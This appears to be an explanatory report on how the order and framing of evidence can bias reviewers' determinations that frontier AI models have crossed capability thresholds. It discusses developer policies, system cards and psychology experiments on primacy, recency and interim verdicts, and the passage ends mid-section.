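# How the order and framing of evidence affect judgments that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

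## How a threshold decision is made and where order enters

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing the work of AI researchers. Several of them publish policies that link those abilities to precautions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. A determination is the recorded decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, and a reviewer is anyone, inside or outside the company, who weighs the evidence for that decision. Developers adopted these policies voluntarily, but the research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

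Reviewers deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold read many pieces of evidence in some order. An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people see the same evidence. For example, a reviewer might conclude that a model has crossed the threshold after reading a strong test result last, but not after reading it first, although the order has no bearing on what the model can do. Researchers have studied order effects in the laboratory and in auditing, grading, courts and forensic science. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the order of evidence in a review of an AI model's capabilities, so the older findings apply only to the extent that those settings resemble how AI developers decide.

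### Two thresholds

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets its thresholds in a policy that went through five versions between February and July 2026. In the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the higher of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, called CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The model would let this team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, whereas with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic determined in its *System Card* (2026)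 for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model does not cross CB-2.

The threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration means progress at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings a threefold gain in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years of progress in one make an 81-fold gain. Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold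 either. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold.

Both thresholds depend on a comparison with something nobody can observe. Reviewers have to imagine what a weapons team could do with the AI of 2023, or how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. No test has a score that corresponds to either threshold.

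### From first test to outside review

Anthropic's June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 illustrates the steps in a threshold decision. Testing comes first and covers several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. According to the *System Card* (2026) released with Mythos 5, experts who tried to get weapons help from the model used an earlier snapshot that lacked its safety training. The automated tests for CB-2 and an exercise with teams of biologists used the finished model. Anthropic did not compare the two copies directly, but it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

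Trials with people take longer than automated tests, so automated results usually come first. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April the company used automated results to help choose the snapshot that outside experts would then examine. Staff would therefore have known some scores before the experts reported. They had begun forming impressions even earlier, because signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable.

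Anthropic's subject-matter experts then write up their findings, and colleagues comment on the draft. The analysis goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy and makes the final determination about the new model. Every three to six months, Anthropic also issues a Risk Report covering all its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the decision on that report after considering the internal comments and any outside comments. They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the same risk.

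Anthropic then publishes the Risk Report with some passages redacted. External review is newer, and Anthropic calls it an experiment. Its policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers models past the automated research threshold and the redactions hide something important, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers receive a private version within a week of the board receiving the report, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The report can change before they do. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, one of the text METR had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes.

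After the first group of experts, hardly anyone in this chain sees the results without someone else's interpretation. The commenting colleagues, the officer, the board and the outside reviewers each receive a document that already contains an argument for a conclusion, although METR also had extensive unpublished data for its review of the August report. Anthropic's published procedures don't specify an order for reading the evidence or include a step for recording a view before opening the draft.

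OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the work in much the same way, so the people who make the final decision hear from others first. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff report test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, the group recommends a finding, and the company's leadership decides, while a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs early warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches such a level, and its governance bodies then judge whether the safety case is adequate.

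### Why no score settles the matter

The order of evidence can matter because test scores alone don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic sets numerical benchmarks for some of its tests but does not treat them as decisive. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, the lower weapons threshold, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. This was below both the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable and Mythos Preview's score of 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the scoring rubric rewards. It still treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because it had not ruled them out for weaker models and would treat a stronger one the same way "without compelling evidence to the contrary".

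CB-2 was a closer call. The most striking evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed it came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Weapons experts also called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. On a task of predicting which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble, its performance held steady when it was given misleading training data that made other models worse.

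Other evidence suggested that the model had not crossed the threshold. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and gave optimistic timelines that it withdrew under questioning. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan proved to have critical gaps. Anthropic had no laboratory confirmation that any of the model's biological designs would work. It also gave impressive short-term results less weight because, in its experience, AI does worse in real settings than on well-defined tests. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

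That reasoning follows no formula. A win by two generalist teams and a pattern of weak ideas can't be measured on the same scale, and a different reviewer could reasonably give either one more weight. The evidence is also limited enough that results can change from one model to the next. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did marginally better than three generalist teams, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Individual experts disagreed more sharply about how much the model helped. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

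Anthropic wrote in April that its determination on Mythos Preview "involves judgment calls". The model had reached the ceiling of many of the most objective tests, which left the company with noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. In the same document, Anthropic moved away from labeling tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out", terms it had used when each result was supposed to bear on a yes-or-no threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces an earlier determination, made in February on automated research, mainly to a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

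The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made the point more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, when he reviewed the November determinations on the next model. In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He thought most of the resulting decisions were good and agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the answer. A reviewer without a fixed standard has more room to be swayed by whatever evidence came first or last.

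### The standard for a judgment free of order effects

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in light of evidence, describes what a reviewer unaffected by order would do. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that a model has crossed a threshold divided by the probability that it has not. Each test result has a likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing that result if the model has crossed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model has not. The reviewer multiplies:

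odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that a win for the generalist teams would occur with 70 percent of models above the threshold and 30 percent of models below it, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. An attack plan with critical gaps would occur with 30 percent of models above and 70 percent below, so its likelihood ratio is 3/7. These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

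| Order of the results | Odds at the start | Odds after one result | Odds after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/3, then 3/7 | 1 (50%) | 7/3 (70%) | 1 (50%) |
| 3/7, then 7/3 | 1 (50%) | 3/7 (30%) | 1 (50%) |

Halfway through, the two reviewers are 40 percentage points apart, and neither has made a mistake. At the end they must agree, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same product. If they differed only in reading order and one finished at 60 percent and the other at 40, the 20-point gap would be an order effect.

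Researchers can check for order effects by giving comparable reviewers the same evidence in different orders and comparing their final judgments. This works even if nobody ever learns the correct answer. It also doesn't require the true likelihood ratio of an expert's report on a model, which nobody knows and careful reviewers will disagree about. Passing the check is weak evidence of good judgment, because a reviewer who ignored the evidence and always answered "not crossed" would also pass.

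The example also assumes that the two results are independent, in the sense that once we know which side of the threshold the model is on, one result tells us nothing further about the other. Real test results often overlap. If two automated tests measure nearly the same skill, a good score on one makes a good score on the other likely whether or not the model has crossed. A reviewer who multiplied 7/3 by 7/3 would arrive at odds of 49/9, or about 84 percent, when the honest figure might be little more than the 70 percent that one test supports. The remedy is to judge each result in light of those already counted:

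ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A = ratio for B × ratio for A given B

Whichever result comes second gets the discount, so the share of credit that each receives depends on the order. The total does not.

### When order should matter

Reviewers have good reason to consider the order in which results were produced. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over successive snapshots is evidence of something different from a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and Anthropic counts trends during training as part of its evidence. A result from the release candidate is also better evidence about the model people will use than a result from a snapshot saved weeks earlier. But a reviewer who reads the dated results in a shuffled order has the same information and should reach the same judgment.

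Corrections are another case. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found that faulty tool calls had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8, and it issued revised scores. The differences were very minor, but a corrected score should replace the old one, not be averaged with it, however large the difference. A correction can also concern the test rather than the score. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening of commercial DNA suppliers, because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work. A reviewer who learns this should give less weight to every result from that test, including those read long before. In April, Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Reviewers should change their judgment sharply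 in response to such news, which can only come late.

Early results also influence which later tests a company runs. Anthropic may skip expensive trials with human participants for a model that does not advance the frontier because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. This can be sensible, but two reviews that began with different early results may then end with different evidence. A difference between their determinations would not count as an order effect under the definition used here, because isolating the effect of order requires comparing reviews of the same evidence.

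### Where order and wording can act

A capability review gives sequence and wording five openings:

- The items of evidence themselves arrive in some order, so a reviewer may read about the winning generalist teams before or after reading about the model's weak ideas.
- An interim verdict, a judgment that someone states before seeing all the evidence, may color how that person reads the rest.
- Earlier models supply a yardstick, as when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July introduced that model's risk assessment by comparing it with Fable 5.
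- The question put to reviewers can change the answer with the facts unchanged, and in May 2026 the test for CB-2 went from whether a model can "significantly help" a weapons team to whether it can substitute for scarce experts.
- Whoever speaks first, whether the expert who drafts the assessment or the most senior person in a meeting, gives everyone else a position to start from.

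## How the order of evidence changes a single judgment

The order of evidence can affect a judgment even when one person reads all of it alone. Psychologists have found both primacy, where earlier evidence counts for more, and recency, where later evidence does. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes a classic example of primacy, in which people rated a person more favorably when a description began with the good traits ("self-disciplined, logical, intelligent, gloomy, cynical, moody") than when it began with the bad ones. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) briefly review experiments with mock jurors. They list early studies in which jurors convicted more often if the incriminating testimony came first, and a larger number in which the side that spoke last had the advantage.

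In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model for predicting which of the two effects will occur. Much of the later research tests or builds on it.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model describes someone who holds a belief, reads an item of evidence, adjusts the belief and goes on to the next item. Each adjustment follows the same equation:

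S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

In a capability review, the symbols would have these meanings:

- S_k is the reviewer's belief, after k items of evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. It runs from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly).
- S_(k−1) is the belief just before item k, so S_0 is the belief before any evidence.
- x_k is the item itself, and s(x_k) is how strongly this reviewer thinks it counts for or against crossing, from −1 to +1.
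- R is the reference point, the value at which an item would leave the belief unchanged. For someone testing a claim, R is 0. For someone estimating a quantity, such as how likable a stranger is, R is the current estimate, and only an item more favorable than that estimate raises it.
- w_k is the weight of the item, between 0 and 1.

The weight depends on what the reviewer already believes:

for evidence against crossing: w_k = α × S_(k−1)

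for evidence of crossing: w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1))

Here α is the reviewer's sensitivity to negative evidence and β is the sensitivity to positive evidence. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignores that kind of evidence, and 1 means full sensitivity. Positive evidence supports the claim that the model has crossed the threshold.

So the weight on negative evidence grows as belief grows, and the weight on positive evidence shrinks. The rationale is that contrary evidence surprises people more when they are nearly convinced. A reviewer whose belief is 0.9 can lose up to 0.9 but gain only 0.1, and the reverse is true for a reviewer at 0.1. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the current belief as an anchor that the same disconfirming item pulls down further when the anchor is larger.

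### Two results, two determinations

Suppose a reviewer starts at 0.5 and is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence. One result, perhaps the generalist teams' win in the crop disease exercise, has a value of +0.4. Another, perhaps the attack plans with critical gaps, has a value of −0.4.

| Order | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, then −0.4 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
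| −0.4, then +0.4 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

A reviewer who answers "crossed" whenever their belief exceeds 0.5 will reach opposite conclusions under the two orders. Each conclusion matches the later result, which is a recency effect.

Both reviewers rise from 50 to 70 percent, but the Bayesian reviewer in the earlier example then drops 20 points, back to 50, while the reviewer in Hogarth and Einhorn's model drops 28 points and ends at 42.

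The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.16, which is 0.4 times 0.4. In general, for one positive and one negative item, the gap equals α × β × the size of the positive item × the size of the negative item. The starting belief does not appear in that product, so starting with an open mind or a firm opinion does not change the gap. A firm opinion can, however, keep both final beliefs on the same side of the cut-off. In this example, the two orders produce opposite determinations for any starting belief between about 0.28 and 0.72.

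Because the gap is a product, order matters most when strong results conflict and the reviewer takes both seriously, which fairly describes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 and novel weapons. Two conflicting items of size 0.1 produce a gap of only 0.01, and a reviewer with half the sensitivity to each kind of evidence would end at 0.48 or 0.52 in the example above. Experiments support this part of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when items conflicted, and a larger one when their values were further apart.

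When all the evidence points the same way, order drops out. Take two positive items, +0.4 and +0.2, and the same starting belief:

+0.4 first: 0.50 → 0.70 → 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76

+0.2 first: 0.50 → 0.60 → 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.76

Each positive item removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. The stronger item removes 40 percent and the weaker one 20 percent, so together they reduce doubt from 0.5 to 0.24 in either order. Similarly, each negative item removes a fixed share of the remaining belief.

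### When the model predicts primacy instead

So far the reviewer has updated after every item. Researchers call it a step-by-step response when people give a judgment after each item, and an end-of-sequence response when they give one judgment after seeing them all. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to think in the way that matched the response requested, if they could. Someone asked for only one judgment about a short, simple set of items can form an impression from the first few and then adjust it once for the rest. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy.

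The model predicts recency again when a task is complex, meaning that each item contains a lot of information or the task is unfamiliar. Holding everything in mind is then too hard, so people adjust their belief after each item even when nobody has asked them to. A long series pushes judgments toward primacy instead, because readers tire and pay less attention, and because each new item is a smaller fraction of what they already know.

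The table gives the model's predictions. The predictions for conflicting evidence follow the summary in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017). The prediction for consistent evidence comes from *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993).

| Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
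|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, short series, simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Conflicting, short series, complex | Recency | Recency |
| Conflicting, long series | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |
| All in one direction | Neither | Neither |

Capability reviews don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Staff who run tests for weeks and form impressions as scores arrive are working more or less step by step, while an executive who reads the finished analysis and decides once gives an end-of-sequence response. Both deal with a long series of complex, conflicting results, for which the model predicts a shift toward primacy.

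That is also where its record is weakest. Pietsch and Messier point to three experiments, published between 2007 and 2015, in which amateur investors read a long series of statements about a company. All three found recency. They suspect the statements were too simple to tire anyone. If so, a dense technical report might produce a different result. They also cite older studies in which primacy disappeared, or turned into recency, when something made people pay closer attention. Primacy in a capability review might therefore depend on how carefully people read the later pages.

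### Conflicting results, together or in turn

The simplest experiments give people two pieces of evidence that disagree. In *Simultaneous versus Sequential Information Processing*, the economists Hoffman, Kagel and Levin (2011) asked 167 Ohio State University students to imagine having a 30 percent chance of a genetic disorder. A laboratory test detects the disorder in 80 percent of people who have it, but also comes back positive for 10 percent of people who don't. One laboratory reports a positive result and another reports a negative one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of having the disorder given both results is 43.2 percent. About a third of the students saw both results at once. The others saw one result, gave an estimate, and then saw the second. Half of this group saw the positive result first.

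Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, ran a larger experiment with about 100 people in each version. A project was equally likely to succeed or fail, and participants estimated its chance of success after receiving two signals of known accuracy. When the signals conflicted, the more accurate one pointed to failure (or the equivalent with the labels swapped). The signals were 85 and 80 percent accurate in the easier version, and 95 and 85 percent accurate in the harder one.

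| Average final estimate, in percent | Correct | Both at once | Last item raises the estimate | Last item lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic disorder | 43.2 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 36.7 |
| Project, easier version | 41.4 | 41.7 | 60.9 | 31.7 |
| Project, harder version | 23.0 | 33.4 | 63.7 | 25.0 |

Every row shows recency, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Order moved the average estimate by about 11 points in the medical problem and by 29 points in the easier project problem, where it also moved the average across the 50 percent line. People who saw the stronger signal first ended up, on average, expecting the project to succeed, although the evidence as a whole favored failure. Forgetting can't explain the recency effect, because participants gave their final estimate moments after their first one and the screen still showed a reminder of the first signal.

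Seeing both results together brought the average answer almost exactly to the correct one in two of the three cases. For the medical problem, the statistical evidence for this advantage is weak, because the two orders differed significantly from each other, but in the main test neither differed significantly from the group that saw both results at once. An accurate average is also not much help to a company that relies on one person's decision, because individual students who saw both results together gave answers from 8 to 90 percent.

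In the harder project problem, even people who saw both signals together gave estimates that were 10 points too high. They underestimated how much better a 95 percent signal is than an 85 percent one. The group that saw the stronger signal last had the most accurate average, because favoring the latest signal happened to offset underrating the stronger one. It would be hard to order evidence this way in a capability review, because someone would first have to decide which result deserves more weight, and that is usually what the reviewers disagree about.

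Agranov and Reshidi also tested what happens when the first piece of information is a background rate instead of a signal. Telling people that 85 percent of such projects fail is mathematically equivalent to showing them an 85 percent accurate signal of failure. The average estimates, 63.8 percent with the background rate and 60.9 percent with the signal, did not differ significantly. Psychologists have long known that people neglect background rates, and Agranov and Reshidi attribute about 86 percent of that neglect in the easier problem to the rate coming first. If reviewers behave the same way, a sensible starting assumption about a model could lose its influence merely because it came first.

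The two experiments also suggest different explanations for recency. In the belief-adjustment model, people near certainty react strongly to contrary evidence. Hoffman and colleagues found that their students reacted too weakly throughout. After a positive result alone, the students put the chance of the disorder at 60.5 percent when it should have been 77.4. After a negative result alone, they said 29.6 percent, hardly below where they started, when it should have been 8.7. They also underreacted to the second result, but the first had moved them so little that the second could still push their estimate past the correct answer. A reviewer who seems swayed by the last test may in fact have given the first one too little weight.

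### Most people unaffected, some affected a great deal

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone shifts by 10 points or that a few people shift by much more. The experiment in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) can distinguish these cases because the same people saw equivalent evidence in several orders. A computer picked one of two decks of cards, one mostly blue and one mostly orange. Participants saw four cards drawn one at a time from the chosen deck, and after each card they stated the probability that the computer had picked each deck. The majority color made up 60 percent of each deck in one version and 80 percent in another. Some sequences had three cards of one color and one of the other, with the odd card in the second, third or fourth position. The odd card's position did not affect the correct final belief.

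With the 60 percent decks, average belief in the favored deck was about 10 points lower when the odd card came last. A statistical procedure then divided the participants into two groups by their answers. The larger group showed almost no order effect. The smaller group included 14 of the 47 people with the 60 percent decks and 11 of the 48 with the 80 percent decks. Their beliefs were between 25.3 and 56.9 points lower when the odd card came last, and they often ended up favoring the deck that three of the four cards counted against. Those who overreacted when the odd card came last of three tended to do so again when it came last of four.

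If capability reviewers resembled these participants, a company that leaves the final decision to one person would have perhaps a one in four chance of a very large order effect. Otherwise the effect would be very small. But reviewers may well not resemble them. The participants were online volunteers who knew exactly how informative each card was, and Sarnoff excluded those who made errors in at least half of their decisions.

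The overreaction also vanished quickly. One more card of the usual color was enough to bring beliefs back into line, so it made almost no difference whether the odd card had come second or third. The belief-adjustment model predicts a more gradual decline. Suppose each card has a value of 0.2, which takes belief from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first card, the correct figure for the 60 percent decks. The model then predicts these final beliefs:

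odd card second: 0.667

odd card third: 0.635

odd card last: 0.595

So moving the odd card from second to third place should lower belief by about 3 points, and moving it from third to last by about 4. Sarnoff observed drops of about 1 point and 10 points. Nearly all of the recency effect in this experiment was a reaction to the last card, when that card broke a pattern. In a capability review, a determination made on the day a surprising result arrives would be at much greater risk of this effect than one made after a few more results.

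### One judgment or eight

The same evidence can produce a recency effect or no order effect, depending on how often people have to state a judgment. Qiao and Lagnado showed this with 159 people and a mock criminal trial, loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defense evidence. Half the participants read the defense evidence first, and the other half read the prosecution evidence first. Some judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

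People who judged after every piece of evidence gave an average final probability of guilt of 67 percent when the prosecution went last and 48 percent when the defense did. Their verdicts also differed by order. Order made no significant difference to the probabilities or verdicts of people who judged after each set of evidence.

In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The average judgment was 61 percent with the prosecution last and 55 percent with the defense last, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Judging the later evidence one piece at a time therefore seemed to cause the recency effect.

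This conflicts with the model, in which a criminal case is a complex task and should produce recency however people respond. Qiao and Lagnado suggest an explanation based on the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, in which people who can wait until the end fit the evidence into a single story of what happened. That story can hold together regardless of which side presented its part first. The result doesn't rule out an order effect for people who judge at the end, since other mock-trial experiments have found one. People in the less frequent condition also gave one judgment halfway through, so they didn't judge only at the end.

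The closest parallel among AI developers is probably a team that updates a running assessment each time a test finishes. The experiment suggests that such a team is more likely to overweight the latest results than a reader who receives the same results in two batches. However, the participants spent only about nine minutes on the whole case and had no relevant expertise. A biologist who has spent weeks with a model will have far more knowledge to build a story from, and could also become more attached to that story.

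### What the current belief leaves out

The belief-adjustment equation makes the strong assumption that everything the reader has seen so far affects the next judgment only through a single number, S_(k−1). Under this assumption, two reviewers who are both at 0.7 would react identically to the next result, even if one got there after a month of testing and the other just read the figure in a summary. Bayes' rule makes the same assumption if the results are independent.

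Sarnoff tested this directly. After the card sequences, participants faced one-card problems in which the computer told them the starting probability. Sarnoff could then compare two answers from the same person, given the same starting probability and the same new card. The person had reached that probability card by card in one case and been told it by the computer in the other.

The answers differed even for people who showed no order effect. With the 60 percent decks, their beliefs after the fourth card were 4 to 13 points more extreme when they had formed them step by step. Across all versions, the difference reached 15 points, about as much as an additional card would justify. The more extreme beliefs were not necessarily less accurate. For the sequences with one odd card, the average final belief with these decks was 68.7 percent, and the correct answer was 69 percent. But the difference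 does mean that a reviewer who has followed the evidence from the start and one who takes over from a summary could disagree about the next result even if both have the same evidence.

This comparison undermines the model's explanation of why a minority overreacted to a late conflicting card. In the model, a conflicting card lowers belief more when current belief is high. But when the computer gave these people the same high starting belief and the same conflicting card, their answers were on average 19 points higher than when the card came at the end of a sequence. They were therefore reacting to the break in a run of agreeing cards.

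Beliefs also rose as cards accumulated, even when the new cards canceled each other out. Two blue cards and one orange card provide the same evidence as a single blue card. With differences in starting beliefs accounted for, participants were 4 to 10 points more confident when the same balance of evidence came later in the sequence. Sarnoff thinks people may be judging the whole collection of cards afresh each time, perhaps by looking at the proportions. Readers of a long capability report in which most results offset each other could become more confident than the balance of evidence supports.

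People seem to sense that their estimates from earlier evidence are unreliable. *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?* (Kang, Agranov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 860 participants. Of those expecting new evidence, 68 percent chose to look at the old evidence again instead of working from their earlier estimate. They were most eager to do so when they were unsure of that estimate, but their choice was unrelated to whether looking again made them more accurate. Of those who wanted to look again, 76 percent took a correctly calculated summary instead when the computer offered one.

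### When the evidence itself looks different

In the equation, order changes an item's weight but not its value s(x_k). Research with soldiers suggests that the value can change too. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes simulator experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, with officers trained to operate the Patriot air defense system. Experienced officers interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order, whether they worked alone or in pairs. Most order experiments use students or online volunteers, but these officers were professionals doing a simulated version of their own job.

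Qiao and Lagnado's trial experiment may show the same thing. At each stage, participants estimated how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these answers to calculate what each person should believe next by Bayes' rule. Among participants who judged after every piece of evidence, actual beliefs did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any single stage. These participants combined the evidence roughly as they should have, given how strong they thought it was, but still showed recency. At least part of the order effect may therefore have come from how strong each piece seemed when they read it, though small errors over the seven stages could also have added up.

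Capability evidence is easier to reinterpret than a colored card. Suppose a model gives an optimistic timeline for a weapons project, then withdraws it when questioned. A reviewer who has just read about an impressive laboratory plan might see a capable assistant that corrects its mistakes. A reviewer who has just read a list of failed plans might see another sign of poor judgment. Better arithmetic would not fix this problem, because neither reviewer would have miscalculated.

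### Practice and training

Most of the evidence on training as a remedy is discouraging. In the 1993 experiments on conflicting evidence, recency remained significant even after training meant to help people understand the task. Pietsch and Messier cite one favorable study, by Messier and Tubbs in 1994, in which additional experience with the material reduced recency.

Learning from results has not been much better at preventing order effects. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which people classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the identification signal. They learned the right answer after each case, but order still influenced their beliefs. In another tactical task, described in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, order effects persisted even after people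 had correctly learned most of the relevant frequencies. Agranov and Reshidi's participants saw the outcome of every project for 20 rounds. In the last five rounds of the easier version, the two orders were still 27 points apart, compared with 29 over the whole experiment.

All these people soon found out whether they had been right, an advantage that capability reviewers mostly lack. A company that decides a model could not replace scarce weapons experts may never learn whether that was true, and by the time it could find out, it will probably be judging a different model.

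## How early results and interim verdicts shape the final one

A reviewer who works through test results for several weeks will usually form a view long before the last one arrives. Stating that view as an interim verdict can change the final verdict on the same evidence, and it often makes people react more strongly to later evidence that contradicts the interim verdict. Even an unstated leaning tends to make the reviewer read the next result in its favor.

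### Stating an interim verdict

White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, first reported the effect of an interim judgment in experiments with pairs of images, one appealing and one unappealing. People either rated the first image or just looked at it, and then always rated the second. Rating the first image made an appealing second image seem better and an unappealing one seem worse.

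*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in judgments of guilt. The participants, all in Poland, were 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each read simplified summaries of six real criminal cases. Every summary had one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence, and the order varied. Participants rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) after reading both parts. For half of the cases, they also gave a rating after the first part.

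In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), when people rated each case once, the average final rating was 4.54 if they read the exonerating evidence last and 5.38 if they read the incriminating evidence last. When people also gave an interim rating, the averages were 4.00 and 5.77. The interim rating doubled the gap between the two orders, from 0.84 to 1.77 points. Individual ratings varied much more than this, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Still, the average rose above the scale's midpoint of 5.5 only when people gave an interim rating and read the incriminating evidence last.

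Legal training did not clearly reduce the effect of order. Across both rating conditions, order moved the average rating by 21 percent of the scale's length for lay people, 14 percent for judges, 12 percent for prosecutors and 8 percent for attorneys. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the experiment included so few prosecutors and attorneys that it could easily have missed a real difference.

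Wojciechowski and colleagues could not check that participants read the parts in the intended order, because they worked from printed booklets in their own time. A supervised pilot with psychology students produced both effects in its first session. When the students judged slightly altered versions of the same cases three weeks later, only the order effect reappeared, and many students recognized the cases. The researchers had also chosen cases in which they thought both effects were plausible. In real trials and capability reviews, the evidence seldom divides into one half that supports a finding and one half that opposes it.

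Evidence from workplaces is weaker. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, surveyed 868 managers and other professionals from 84 organizations in four experiments. Participants said twice how they felt about their business unit's strategy, with 88 other questions in between. They rated the general state of their organization before one of these two answers, and only had to think about it before the other.

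In the first experiment, people who rated the strategy below the organization gave the strategy an average of 4.46 out of 7, compared with 5.15 when they had not rated the organization. People who rated the strategy above the organization gave the strategy an average of 5.91, compared with 5.35 when they had not rated the organization. This resembles the effect in the legal cases, but White and colleagues sorted people into groups using one of the ratings they then compared. Someone who happened to give the strategy an unusually low rating would be put in the first group, and would probably give a higher rating the other time anyway. White and colleagues argue that the sorting does not favor either outcome. The legal experiment does not have this problem because the researchers decided which evidence came last.

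### Why an interim verdict might matter

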